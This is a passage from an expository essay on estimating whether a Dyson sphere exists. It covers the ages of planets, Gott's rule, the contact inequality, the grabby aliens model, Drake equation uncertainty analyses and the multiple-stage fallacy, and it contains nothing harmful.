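Dyson's prediction only partly follows the pattern. Nobody in 1960 had built anything resembling his biosphere, and he used physics to predict the heat it would give off. But he took the 1% growth rate, the pressure of population on resources and the comfortable temperature from Earth.

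## Allowing for civilisations older than ours

Dyson began with the claim that any beings we observe have almost certainly existed for millions of years. If he was right, it is a mistake to picture aliens with slightly improved human technology. Whether he was right depends on when other civilisations could have begun and how long they last.

### The ages of Earth-like planets

The Sun and the Earth are about 4.6 billion years old, and most rocky planets in our part of the universe are probably older. Lineweaver (2001), in *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe*, combined the history of star formation with the gradual build-up of elements heavier than helium, which rocky planets need, and assumed that giant planets close to their stars destroy any Earth-like planets there. He estimated that Earth-like planets around Sun-like stars are 6.4 ± 0.9 billion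 years old on average, and that 74% of them are older than Earth.

Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues (2016), in *Terrestrial planets across space and time*, used computer models of galaxy formation and found an average age of 7.3 billion years for rocky planets around Sun-like stars and 8.4 billion years for those around M-dwarfs.

These averages describe planets as they are now, in the nearby universe. We see distant galaxies as they were long ago, so the planets whose light could be reaching us from the whole observable universe have an average age of only 1.7 billion years. Lapi, Boco and colleagues (2024) similarly estimate in *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate* that this larger population includes about 10¹⁸ habitable Earths, of which only a few times 10¹⁷ are older than ours. The case for older neighbours therefore holds for our galaxy and nearby ones,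 but not for searches billions of light years away.

*KOI-3158* (2015) describes a star about 11.2 billion years old, whose roughly Earth-sized planets were already older when Earth formed than Earth is today. The evidence is less clear for planets in habitable zones. *Probing the Limits of Habitability* (2025) lists 67 rocky ones, and 22 of the 46 host stars with age estimates are nominally older than the Sun, which is just under half, compared with Lineweaver's estimate of three quarters. But telescopes find some kinds of planet more easily than others, and *What the Solar System Can Teach Us About Rocky Exoplanets* (2026) notes that estimates of stellar ages often have large errors.

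An old planet may not have an old civilisation. Lineweaver lists the assumptions needed to treat his results as the ages of life elsewhere. The first are that life needs heavier elements, lives mainly on the surfaces of Earth-like planets, and lasts a long time once it starts. Another is that the build-up of heavy elements matters more than other changes over cosmic history, such as the rate of nearby stellar explosions. For civilisations, we must also assume that evolution takes about as long to produce them elsewhere as it did here, and that they survive.

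Both additions are doubtful. The hard-steps argument implies that intelligent life usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. Old planets may also differ from ours, since *A link between rocky exoplanet composition and stellar age* (2024) reports that rocky planets around older stars tend to be less dense. Lineweaver's average planet is older than Earth will be when the brightening Sun ends complex life here. Stars smaller than the Sun brighten more slowly, but a civilisation two billion years older than ours, on a planet orbiting a twin of the Sun, would have had to survive the loss of its biosphere or leave the planet.

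The planets do show that civilisations could have begun at very different times. Suppose that their starting dates are spread evenly over the past five billion years. If they all survive, only one in 5,000 is less than a million years old, and Dyson's claim holds. If none survives for more than 500 years, every civilisation we might find is at most 500 years old, however old its planet. Whether the claim holds therefore depends mainly on how long civilisations last.

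### Gott's rule

The only evidence about how long technological civilisations last is our own, which hasn't ended. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a rule for estimating how much longer something will last from its present age. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) retells how he thought of it at the Berlin Wall in 1969. The Wall was then eight years old, and Gott saw no reason to think he was visiting at a special time, so there was a 50% chance that he was in the middle half of its existence. If he was at the start of that half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, or 24 years. If he was at the end, its future would be a third as long as its past, or two and two-thirds years. The Wall came down 20 years later, within that range.

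To get the general rule, let x be the fraction of the total duration that has passed, and suppose that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The future is then (1 − x)/x times as long as the past. There is a 95% chance that x lies between 0.025 and 0.975. At 0.025 the future is 0.975/0.025 = 39 times the past, and at 0.975 it is 1/39 of the past. The same reasoning gives the chance that the future is at least Y times as long as the past:

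P(future ≥ Y × past) = 1 / (1 + Y)

Humans have had radio technology for about 130 years, so the rule gives a 95% chance that it will last between about 3 and 5,100 more years. The rule can also give a probability for link 2 of the Dyson sphere chain, that a civilisation lasts long enough for very large engineering. Dyson estimated that growth at 1% a year would take about 3,000 years to make a sphere worthwhile. That is 23 times as long as radio has existed, so the rule gives a 1/24 chance, or about 4%, that radio technology will last that much longer.

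The result depends heavily on what the forecaster takes to have begun:

| What began | Age (years) | 95% range for its future (years) | Chance of at least 3,000 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio technology | 130 | 3 to 5,100 | 4% |
| Farming | 10,000 | 260 to 390,000 | 77% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 5,100 to 7.8 million | 99% |

The rows apply to different questions, since our species could survive without radio. But a forecaster could reasonably say that link 2 concerns any technology that can develop into space engineering, and nobody can say exactly when such technology began.

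The physicist Carlton Caves raised a more basic objection, which he sharpened in a second paper (Caves, 2008). He argued that Gott's reasoning is correct only for something whose age we don't know. About half the people at a baseball game are in the first half of their lives, but a 60-year-old spectator does not have a 50% chance of reaching 120. Once we know the age, we should start from a prior for the total duration, rule out every duration shorter than the present age, and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

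This gives Gott's rule only if the prior chance of lasting longer than T is proportional to 1/T. The chance that something of age t reaches age (1 + Y)t is then 1/((1 + Y)t) divided by 1/t, which is 1/(1 + Y). Under that prior, half of the things that reach any given age, whether a day or a million years, go on to double it. People and dogs don't follow this pattern, because their bodies wear out over a known period.

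In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and offered Gott a bet on each of the six that were over ten years old. Caves would win $1,000 if the dog died before reaching twice its current age, and Gott would win $2,000 if it didn't. Under Gott's rule, he had an even chance of winning each bet. Gott declined, saying that his rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the list. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

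Caves still thinks the rule is the best available when nobody can identify a relevant time scale. Technological civilisations come closer to that case than dogs do, since we have never watched one grow old. But we know something about our own hazards, such as nuclear weapons, and the rule ignores everything except age. It is also doubtful that we are asking at a random time. People wonder how long radio-using civilisations last because radio is new, and if every civilisation asks soon after inventing it, most will get an answer that is too short. A forecaster can use 4% as a starting point for link 2, but should allow for much higher values.

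### Who is present at a random moment

If 99 of every 100 civilisations last 1,000 years and the other lasts a million, the 99 exist for 99,000 years in total and the other for 1,000,000. If their starting dates are random, about 91% of the civilisations that exist at any given moment will therefore be long-lived. Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, compare this to an old forest, where trees that live for more than 1,000 years might be 1% of all the trees that ever grow but 10% of those standing on the day of a visit.

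They work this out for lifetimes that follow an exponential distribution, in which a civilisation is equally likely to end in any year, however old it is. If the average lifetime is τ (tau), the probability density of a lifetime L is

p(L) = (1/τ) e^(−L/τ)

A civilisation that lasts twice as long is twice as likely to exist at a given moment, so for those present we multiply by L and rescale:

p(L, given present) = (L/τ²) e^(−L/τ)

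The average of this second distribution is 2τ. The extra weight shows most clearly among the longest-lived:

| Lifetime | Share of all civilisations | Share of those present at a random moment |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than τ | 37% | 74% |
| Longer than 3τ | 5% | 20% |
| Longer than 5τ | 0.7% | 4% |

On average, we would detect a civilisation halfway through its life, so the average age of those we detect would be τ. Without the extra weight on longer-lived civilisations, it would be τ/2.

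Nobody knows the average lifetime τ, so Kipping and colleagues estimate it from humanity's age, A. The probability that a civilisation lasts at least as long as ours has is e^(−A/τ), so our survival is evidence against averages much shorter than A but not against long ones. The researchers combine this with a prior that allows τ to be anything up to some maximum. If that maximum is more than about 2.7 times our age, the first civilisation we detect will probably be older than ours. If we count our age from the invention of radio, the maximum only has to exceed about 350 years.

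They call the result a "contact inequality", by analogy with wealth inequality. In one version, they chose the maximum so that humanity's age is the median for all civilisations. The oldest 1% then make 4% of first contacts. Ćirković makes the same point by comparing us to someone who has just learnt to swim, who should expect a random swimmer to have more experience.

This is good evidence for "older than us" but not for Dyson's "millions of years". If lifetimes are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1,000 years, a million-year-old civilisation is practically impossible. How much older the others are depends on the maximum the forecaster allows for τ, and one unfinished example can't determine that maximum. Kipping and colleagues don't consider that detecting anybody would itself be evidence for great ages, because there would be more civilisations to detect if they lasted a long time.

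The shape of the distribution matters too. Kipping and colleagues chose the exponential mainly for its simplicity, and found that it roughly fits the lifespans of families of fossil organisms. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, instead consider lifetimes whose expected remainder is proportional to the civilisation's present age. They show that the first technosignature we detect need not then be very long-lived. For example, if every civilisation lasts at least 100 years and the chance of lasting longer than L years is (100/L)², then one that has lasted t years, where t is at least 100, can expect on average another t. Yet half of the civilisations present at a random moment have total lifetimes under 200 years. Longer-lived civilisations are more likely to be present at any given moment, but they are too rare to be typical.

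The contact inequality also assumes that the chance of detection rises with lifetime. Kipping and colleagues accept that their conclusion would reverse if ageing made civilisations so much harder to detect that long-lived ones were less likely to be noticed overall. *The Eschatian Hypothesis* (2025) considers civilisations that are conspicuous, or "loud", only briefly. A source 10,000 times as bright is visible from 100 times as far away, and so across a million times the volume. If civilisations spend a millionth of their time in a loud phase, that phase must be more than 10,000 times as bright as the quiet one for us to be likely to detect a loud civilisation first. The first civilisation we find might then be in an unusual state, whatever its age.

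Structures can also outlast the civilisations that built them. Balbi and Ćirković (2021), in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, point out that civilisations lasting about 1,000 years on average could still leave many signs that last a million years or more. If one in 100 such civilisations leaves a structure that lasts ten million years, there will be, on average, 100 of these structures for every living civilisation at any given time. Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022), in *The Case for Technosignatures*, argue that Earth and humanity may be poor guides to how long technology lasts, since it can outlast even the star it was built around.

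In the Dyson sphere chain, this weighting belongs in link 6, the chance that the structure is standing when we look. Link 2 is the share of all civilisations ever to arise that last long enough to build one, so the forecaster should use the unweighted distribution there. Weighting both links would count the advantage of long life twice.

### Light sails or Dyson spheres

If the civilisations we might detect are older than ours, their technology may be less familiar to us. Cowie (2022) touches on this in *Arguing About Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, where he criticises Loeb's claim that 'Oumuamua was a light sail. He thinks it fair to assume that any species able to build a Dyson sphere could also build a light sail, while many that could build a sail could not build a sphere. He says one might therefore argue that, "all else equal", we should be more confident that light sails exist than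 that Dyson spheres do.

Ćirković replies with a thought experiment. An alien looking at Earth through an extremely powerful telescope sees one object that might be a horse-drawn chariot and another that might be a jet aircraft. Any society that makes jets could also make chariots, and societies were making chariots about 4,000 years before anyone could build a jet. By Cowie's reasoning, the alien should expect to see more chariots than jets. But there are millions of jet flights a year and hardly any chariots outside museums and re-enactments, because new technology displaces old. Ćirković thinks that much older civilisations would likewise have given up sails.

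He is right that being able to build something doesn't mean using it, and one counterexample is enough to show that. He also claims that displacement is a basic feature of technology everywhere, but this is a generalisation from human history, which only partly supports it. People still make knives, bricks and wheels in enormous numbers, thousands of years after inventing them. A new technology displaces an old one when it does the same job better or more cheaply. Aircraft and chariots both carry people, but a Dyson sphere collects energy and a sail moves a spacecraft, so the sphere would not replace the sail and might even power the lasers that push it. A better way to travel could replace the sail, but we don't know whether one exists.

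The same reasoning counts against Dyson spheres. If old civilisations abandon their early inventions, they may have replaced starlight with a better source of energy. Greater age therefore makes link 2 easier to satisfy, because there has been more time to build, but it makes link 4, the choice of starlight, harder to predict.

Displacement by newer technology also matters less in space. Chariots are rare today partly because the old ones rotted. A sail that has left its planetary system may drift for a very long time, so the number that exist depends on how many were ever launched, including by civilisations that later found something better.

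Ćirković also argues that a sphere is between a million and a trillion times easier to observe than a sail, and this argument doesn't depend on displacement. He estimates that the Galaxy has about 75 billion Earth-like planets and that the inhabitants of a significant share of them could eventually detect a single Dyson sphere. Even in a system that a sail visits, observers would have only a short time to detect it. Astronomers found 'Oumuamua after it had passed the Sun and observed it for about two months.

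That factor compares one sphere with one sail. If there are a billion sails for every sphere, the factor falls to somewhere between a thousandth and a thousand, and it is no longer clear which we should expect to see first. A civilisation that could enclose a star could presumably make a billion sails, but whether it would choose to depends on its motives.

Cowie would probably accept much of the point about visibility. He imagines a million species across the Galaxy, each launching its own equivalent of the Voyager 2 probe, and thinks our chance of ever meeting one would plausibly be very poor. He and Ćirković are mostly answering different questions. More civilisations can probably build sails than spheres, but if the Galaxy contained one sail and one sphere, we would be far more likely to notice the sphere.

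### Our own date as evidence

Behroozi and Peeples (2015), in *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation*, calculate that Earth formed after about 80% of the similar planets that exist now, but before at least 92% of those that will ever form. Most stars will also far outlive the Sun, some lasting about 2,000 times as long.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, argue that humans have appeared surprisingly early. If evolution must complete several hard steps to produce a civilisation, it is much more likely to do so on long-lived planets, so most civilisations should appear on those planets in the distant future. With six hard steps, humans are among the earliest 11% or so of civilisations even if no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion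 years, humans are among the earliest 1%.

Their explanation is that there is a deadline. Some civilisations, which they call "grabby", expand at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Once they have filled the universe, nobody can appear in an empty region as we did, so observers like us can only exist early. Hanson and colleagues estimate the model's three parameters as follows:

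- **The number of hard steps** comes from the timing of events in Earth's history, and they take six as a middle value.
- **The rate at which grabby civilisations appear** comes from our date, which they treat as a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations begin. They say this works even if humans never expand, just as someone on a strange planet can estimate its gravity from how high they could jump, without jumping.
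- **The speed of expansion** comes from our seeing no alien regions in the sky. If grabby civilisations expand at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after the first light from their region does, so few observers ever see them coming. The team concludes that they expand at more than half the speed of light.

The model implies that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that our descendants could meet them in roughly 200 million to two billion years. It also implies that we are probably alone in our galaxy, unless very few quiet civilisations ever become grabby. With six hard steps, we should expect at least one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if quiet civilisations outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one. To expect one that is active now, the ratio must be more than ten million to one, assuming that quiet civilisations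 last a million years.

Our date is legitimate evidence, but it is only one data point. Some civilisation has to be in the earliest 11%, and a result that arises by chance one time in nine is weak evidence for any explanation. The stronger figure of 1% requires planets around small stars to stay habitable for a very long time. The puzzle itself requires hard steps, which Mills and colleagues question. Hanson and colleagues accept that the puzzle largely disappears if there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

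The speed estimate also assumes that we would notice a region that aliens controlled. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread while giving off little that we could detect. If so, the fact that we see no frontier is only weak evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues allow for a similar possibility and suggest that astronomers could look for faint circular borders in the sky.

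The model also reveals a problem with the Dyson sphere chain. Link 3 requires energy use to keep growing until it exceeds what a planet can supply. If a civilisation already used its star's whole output and its energy use kept growing at 1% a year, in about 2,500 years it would want as much energy as 100 billion stars produce. It couldn't travel fast enough to collect that much in time, but it would have good reason to spread, and it could cross the Galaxy within tens of millions of years. If such a civilisation were even 100 million years old, we would expect to see collectors around a large share of the Galaxy's stars. A lone Dyson sphere would therefore have to belong to a civilisation that is young, has died out, or stopped growing after it enclosed its star.

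## Putting numbers on the chain and multiplying them

The best-known chain of claims about aliens is the Drake equation. In 1960 the astronomer Frank Drake used a radio telescope at Green Bank, West Virginia, to listen for signals from two nearby Sun-like stars. He wrote the equation while planning a conference there the next year. It gives N, the number of civilisations in the Galaxy whose signals could be detected now:

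N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

- **R** is the number of stars that form in the Galaxy each year.
- **f_p** is the fraction of stars that have planets.
- **n_e** is the average number of habitable planets around each star that has planets.
- **f_l** is the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins.
- **f_i** is the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves.
- **f_c** is the fraction of intelligent species that give off detectable signals.
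- **L** is the average number of years for which they do so.

Multiplying all the factors except L gives the number of civilisations that become detectable each year. Multiplying that by L gives the number detectable at any one time, just as a hotel with ten arrivals a day and an average stay of three days has about 30 guests. *Indigenizing the Drake Equation* (2026) puts star formation at about two solar masses a year. If that means two stars a year, one star in five has a habitable planet, and f_l, f_i and f_c are each 0.1, a new civilisation becomes detectable every 2,500 years on average. If each stays detectable for 10,000 years, N is 4.

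Each fraction in the Drake equation applies only to the cases that passed the previous one, as the product rule requires. The factors up to f_c correspond roughly to the first link of the Dyson sphere chain, except that the link also counts civilisations that have died out. L corresponds to links 2 and 6, which concern how long things last.

### Why one best guess per factor misleads

Most people who use the equation give each term a single number. Bertolami (2025), in *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology*, takes the conditional probabilities in the chain to lie between 0.1 and 1, and uses about one in 10,000 for their product. His reasons are that planets form around stars, complex life evolves from simple life, and civilisations come from complex life. These reasons show that each step needs the one before it, but not that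 it usually follows. The minimum of 0.1 also assumes that at least a tenth of planets develop life, although that fraction is the most uncertain number in the chain.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses an invented example to show what goes wrong when best guesses are multiplied. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the huge number of places where civilisations could arise and the lack of any sign of them. In the example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises around a given star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations. If the chance per star really were one in a billion, the probability that no star produced a civilisation would be e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about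 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so a galaxy without any would be very hard to explain.

A Monte Carlo simulation draws each factor at random from its range, multiplies the nine numbers, and repeats this many times. Sandberg and colleagues' simulated galaxy was empty 21% of the time. The expected number of civilisations, which is the product of the factors and the number of stars, was below one in about a quarter of draws.

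The average over all the draws is still 100, because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. But the median is about 9, and only 18% of draws exceed 100. A few very large draws, up to a maximum of 51,200, raise the average. Most draws are low because a factor can be at most twice its best guess but can be many times smaller, and one very small factor shrinks the whole product. Each factor has a 5% chance of being less than a tenth of its best guess, so there is a 37% chance that at least one of the nine is.

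The blogger Scott Alexander gives a simpler case in *SSC Journal Club*. If God tosses a coin and makes ten billion civilisations on heads and none on tails, the average is five billion. But finding none shouldn't puzzle anyone, because it only means the coin landed tails.

### Ranges in place of guesses

Sandberg and colleagues started with published estimates of N. These run from 0.0003 to 100 million, a spread of about eleven powers of ten, and 64% of them are above 100. The historian Steven Dick had complained that estimates differed by eight powers of ten. Sandberg and colleagues think even eleven is too narrow, because each estimate treats its factors as known.

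"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" split the published estimates into their factors, picked a value for each factor at random from those in the literature, and multiplied them. Many repetitions gave a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100, but 30% of the draws gave fewer than one. Even people who accept the literature's optimism therefore have reason to think there is a nearly one in three chance that we are alone in the Galaxy.

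They then set their own range for each factor. For every factor except f_l, they used a log-uniform distribution.

| Factor | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| R | 1 to 100 a year | Astronomical measurements, widened somewhat |
| f_p | 0.1 to 1 | Different methods point to a value near 1 |
| n_e | 0.1 to 1 | Counts any rocky planet in a habitable zone |
| f_l | See below | Unknown chemistry |
| f_i | 0.001 to 1 | Published estimates |
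| f_c | 0.01 to 1 | Published estimates |
| L | 100 to 10 billion years | The Galaxy is not old enough for longer lifetimes to add to N |

For f_l, they started from a rate. Let λ be the number of times life begins per unit of volume and time in suitable material, V the volume of that material on a planet, and t the time available. The average number of origins on a planet is λVt, and the fraction of planets on which life begins at least once is

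f_l = 1 − e^(−λVt)

The time available for life to begin could be anything from about 10 million to 10 billion years, a range of three powers of ten. The volume in which it could begin is uncertain by 20 or more powers of ten, since life might need a thin film of minerals near a hot spring, or might begin anywhere in an ocean.

The rate λ is far more uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues illustrate this with proteins, chains that work only when folded into the right shape. If a medium-sized protein had to try shapes at random, finding the right one would take more than 10²⁰⁰ times the present age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has favoured chains that fold easily, but there was no evolution before life began. The rate could be extremely low if the first self-copying molecules had to form by a blind search, or high if chemistry offered a shortcut. The time a blind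 search takes grows exponentially with the size of its target, so even a modest uncertainty about that size makes the rate uncertain by many powers of ten.

In "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", Sandberg, Drexler and Ord allowed for about 200 powers of ten of uncertainty in how often life begins. They gave λVt, the expected number of origins of life per suitable planet, a log-normal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. They set the median at one origin per planet, which they considered generous to life. About half of the probability then falls on rates at which most or nearly all suitable planets develop life, and about a sixth on rates below 10⁻⁵⁰ per planet.

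With these ranges, the mean of N is 27 million and the median is 0.32. N has a 52% chance of being below 1 and a 38% chance of being below 10⁻¹⁰, in which case we would probably be alone in the observable universe. N is an average, so a galaxy with an N of 0.5 could still contain a civilisation. Sandberg and colleagues found that treating N below 1 as "alone" changes the probability that we are alone in the Galaxy by only about one percentage point.

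Almost all of this comes from one factor. With every other factor fixed at the most optimistic published value, the probability of being alone was still 41% for the Galaxy and 32% for the observable universe.

*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose that civilisations appear at empty sites at one rate and die out at another. The long-run share of occupied sites then depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If that ratio could be anything from 10⁻²⁰ to 10²⁰, with each power of ten equally probable, there is only about a 10% chance that between 1% and 99% of sites are occupied. The cosmos is then probably either nearly empty or nearly full. Since it doesn't look full, anyone who expects a moderate number of civilisations needs a reason for the ratio to fall in the narrow range that would produce that number.

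### Objections to the distribution for life's origin

The standard deviation of 50 powers of ten is a judgement, and some results depend on it more than others. Baak and Snoek repeated the simulation, got 48% for the Galaxy and 26% for the observable universe, and noticed that the original distribution had a flatter tail. The difference probably arose because their software measured the 50 in natural logarithms, which would make it about 22 powers of ten. That spread gives almost exactly their figures. The last two rows of the table apply the same method with narrower spreads.

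| Standard deviation of λVt (powers of ten) | Probability of being alone in the Galaxy | Probability of being alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (Sandberg and colleagues) | 52% | 38% |
| 22 (probably Baak and Snoek) | 48% | 26% |
| 10 | about 41% | about 10% |
| 5 | about 32% | about 1% |

The figure for the Galaxy changes slowly with the spread in f_l, because a modestly low f_l is enough to leave the Galaxy empty. An empty observable universe requires an extremely small f_l, so the figure for the universe depends on how much weight the forecaster gives to such values. The Dyson sphere chain concerns the Galaxy, so the exact spread matters much less there.

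Our own existence also limits how small f_l can be. When Baak and Snoek discarded the draws that would probably have left the observable universe with no civilisation, the probability that we are alone in it fell from 26% to 2.4%. For the Galaxy, the probability fell only from 48% to 32%. Like their lower limit, this result assumes that the observable universe is the right region in which to count civilisations.

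In 2020 James Fodor argued in *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved* that the method is biased towards finding that we are alone. Most of the factors can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily close to 0, so adding uncertainty mostly extends the range downwards. For example, Sandberg and colleagues widen their range because other genetic systems might be possible, but an extra way for life to work should, if anything, make life more likely. A commenter replied that multiplying probabilities isn't biased, which is true but doesn't address how people choose the ranges. A forecaster who widens a range should say whether the new consideration makes success harder, easier or just less certain.

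Fodor also objected that Sandberg and colleagues treated f_l differently from the other factors. When he gave it a log-uniform range taken from published estimates, as for f_i, the probability of being alone in the observable universe fell to 0.004%, while the probability of being alone in the Galaxy stayed near 50%. He checked six of the lowest published estimates that Sandberg and colleagues had collected for f_l and f_i, and found that four did not match their sources. These mismatches weaken their calculation from published estimates, but not the one from their own ranges.

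Using his own preferred ranges for all the factors, Fodor found only a 6% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy. Those ranges include 0.01 to 1 for f_l and up to 100 habitable planets and moons per system. He bases the f_l range on Lineweaver and Davis's argument from life's early start, but that argument relied on a prior that favoured high rates, so the lower limit of 0.01 needs some other justification.

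The simulation also draws each factor separately, as if knowing one gave no information about the others. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (Verendel and Häggström, 2015) suggests that a universe may generally favour or generally hinder complexity, so that the factors would tend to be high or low together. Sandberg and colleagues tested two possible sources of correlation, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts that sterilise them, and found modest effects.

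### What silence does to the numbers

Sandberg and colleagues used Bayes' rule to work out how much the lack of any detection should change their 52% estimate of the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy. Finding no civilisation around 1,000 stars raises it to 53%, and finding none within about 60 light years raises it to 57%. They also used the Ĝ search, which found no galaxy whose inhabitants capture most of its starlight. That result raises the estimate to 66% if there is a 50% chance that such civilisations are possible and, if they are, each civilisation has a 1% chance of becoming one. The absence of settlers in our part of the Galaxy raises it to 99.6%, but only on the assumption that any civilisation with enough time would have settled here.

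In each case, the evidence most reduces the estimate of the factor with the widest range. The median of f_l drops by a factor of 7 to 10³⁷, and that of L by a factor of about two at most. They conclude that an empty sky is only weak evidence that civilisations die young. That conclusion would fail if researchers narrowed the uncertainty about the early factors to less than about seven powers of ten.

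Using a single value for the early factors points to another explanation for the lack of detected signals. Civiletti (2025) calculates in *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI* that if a civilisation transmits for l years, the chance that its signal is crossing Earth now is about 0.6 × l/50,000, where 50,000 light years is the Galaxy's radius and l is much smaller than 50,000. If one new civilisation appears each year and transmits for about 630 years, about 630 are transmitting at any time. Each signal has a 0.76% chance of crossing Earth now, so the probability that at least one is doing so is 99%.

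If civilisations appear at a rate of about one a year and we would notice any signal they sent, the lack of signals suggests that they transmit for less than about 630 years. If the rate could be a billion times lower, the silence may mean only that there are few of them.

Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, include distance and timing in their simulation. Each simulated planet moves at random between four stages (no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age") and can fall back to an earlier one. They ask how likely it is that a signal from within 500 light years, a region with about two million stars, has reached Earth in the past 65 years.

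Single guesses, mostly based on Earth's history, gave 23%, but the result was very sensitive to those guesses. When Spahn and Teufl cut the chance that an intelligent or Space Age species collapses from 10% to 1%, their upper estimate reached 100%. When they also shortened the average Space Age from 1,000 years to 100, that estimate fell to 43%.

They therefore drew eight of the inputs at random 100,000 times, keeping the 500 light years fixed. The median chance of contact was below 0.07 if 10% of stars have a habitable planet, and below 0.42 if 60% do. In cases where a planet takes about as long as Earth to reach its Space Age, the median stayed below 0.06. Most results were close to 0 or 1, so few were near 0.42.

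Spahn and Teufl call their ranges arbitrary, and their cap on the average time life takes to appear matters a great deal. They set it at 10 billion years, so life is never very rare in their model. Their low figures come largely from assuming that civilisations last at most 10,000 years on average and that signals travel at most 500 light years. Dyson spheres could exceed both limits, since they might outlast their builders and be visible from across the Galaxy.

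### Numbers for the Dyson sphere

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and no evidence singles them out. Give each of the last five links a probability of one half, supposing the earlier ones true. A given civilisation then passes all five with probability 0.5⁵ = 1/32, or 3.1%. If 100 other civilisations arise in the Galaxy and act independently, the probability that at least one builds a Dyson sphere that stands when we look is

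1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰ = 0.96

If no other civilisation arises, the probability is zero. Suppose the first link also has a probability of one half, with equal chances of 100 civilisations and none. The overall probability is then the average of 96% and 0%, or 48%. Using the average number of civilisations, 50, in the formula would wrongly give 80%. This is the same kind of mistake as treating God's coin toss as five billion civilisations.

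"One half" can also mean different things. It might mean that half of all civilisations pass the link, or that the share could be anything from none to all, with an average of one half. Or it might mean that either all civilisations pass or none do, with equal probability, as when some unknown law of engineering determines the outcome for all of them.

| Meaning of "one half" for links 2 to 6 | Average number of Dyson spheres | Probability of at least one, given 100 civilisations | Overall probability |
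|---|---|---|---|
| Half of civilisations pass each link | 1.6 | 96% | 48% |
| The share that passes is unknown, from 0 to 1 | 1.6 | 56% | 28% |
| Either all pass or none do | 1.6 | 3.1% | 1.6% |

The average is the same in every row, but the probability of finding anything differs by a factor of about 30. In the bottom row, a hundred civilisations give no better chance of finding anything than one would, because they all succeed or fail together.

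These figures also show that research on how often life and intelligence arise is far more useful than better guesses about how many civilisations prefer starlight. In the top row, finding out whether the first link holds would move the overall probability from 48% to either 96% or zero. Learning that 90% of civilisations turn to starlight, instead of half, would raise it only to 50%, and learning that 10% do would lower it to 23%. With 10,000 civilisations instead of 100, even the 10% figure would hardly matter, because the Galaxy would still almost certainly contain a sphere.

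The exception is a question that has the same answer for every civilisation, such as whether a star can be enclosed at all or whether another energy source always beats starlight. In the bottom row, settling link 4 would change the forecast as much as settling the first link. Engineers could study such questions without any evidence about aliens, for example by working out whether a swarm of collectors can stay in stable orbits and whether fusion would be cheaper.

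### Working rules

Each link's probability should be conditional on the earlier links. For link 4, that means the share of long-lasting civilisations that turn to starlight once their energy use exceeds what their planet can supply. The share of all civilisations that do so would be too low if most of them never need that much energy.

A forecaster should use ranges for the probabilities in the chain and choose the distribution over each range deliberately. Verendel and Häggström point out that a uniform distribution from 0 to 1 gives values below 10⁻⁵⁰ a probability of only 10⁻⁵⁰. That all but rules out the possibility that life needs one long molecule to assemble by chance, which they think should be taken seriously. A log-uniform distribution allows for it. They set its lowest value at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary, so a forecaster should try several lowest values.

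A spreadsheet is enough to multiply the distributions themselves rather than their averages. Each row contains one value drawn from every range and the product of those values, with the same value of a link used for every civilisation in that row. The formula for "at least one" then converts each row's product into a probability, and the last step is to average these probabilities across the rows.

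Estimates should include the spread as well as the mean. On its own, Sandberg and colleagues' mean of 27 million civilisations would suggest a crowded Galaxy, but their median is 0.32. Similarly, an average of 1.6 Dyson spheres should be given with the probability that there are none, which ranges from 52% to more than 98% in the table.

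## Checking whether the chain has made the answer too low

Multiplying enough probabilities makes almost anything look unlikely. With five links at one half each, a civilisation had a 3.1% chance of building a Dyson sphere that is still standing when we look, and each further link at one half would halve that. The small answer may be correct, but the same procedure also gives small answers for events that go on to happen. In 2016 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages an event must pass through, gives each too low a probability, and multiplies them, so the event looks far less likely than it is.

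### Donald Trump's six stages

Yudkowsky's example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver of FiveThirtyEight, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to survive: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the first contests in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes Silver's explanation that the 2% came from a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplies to 1.6%.

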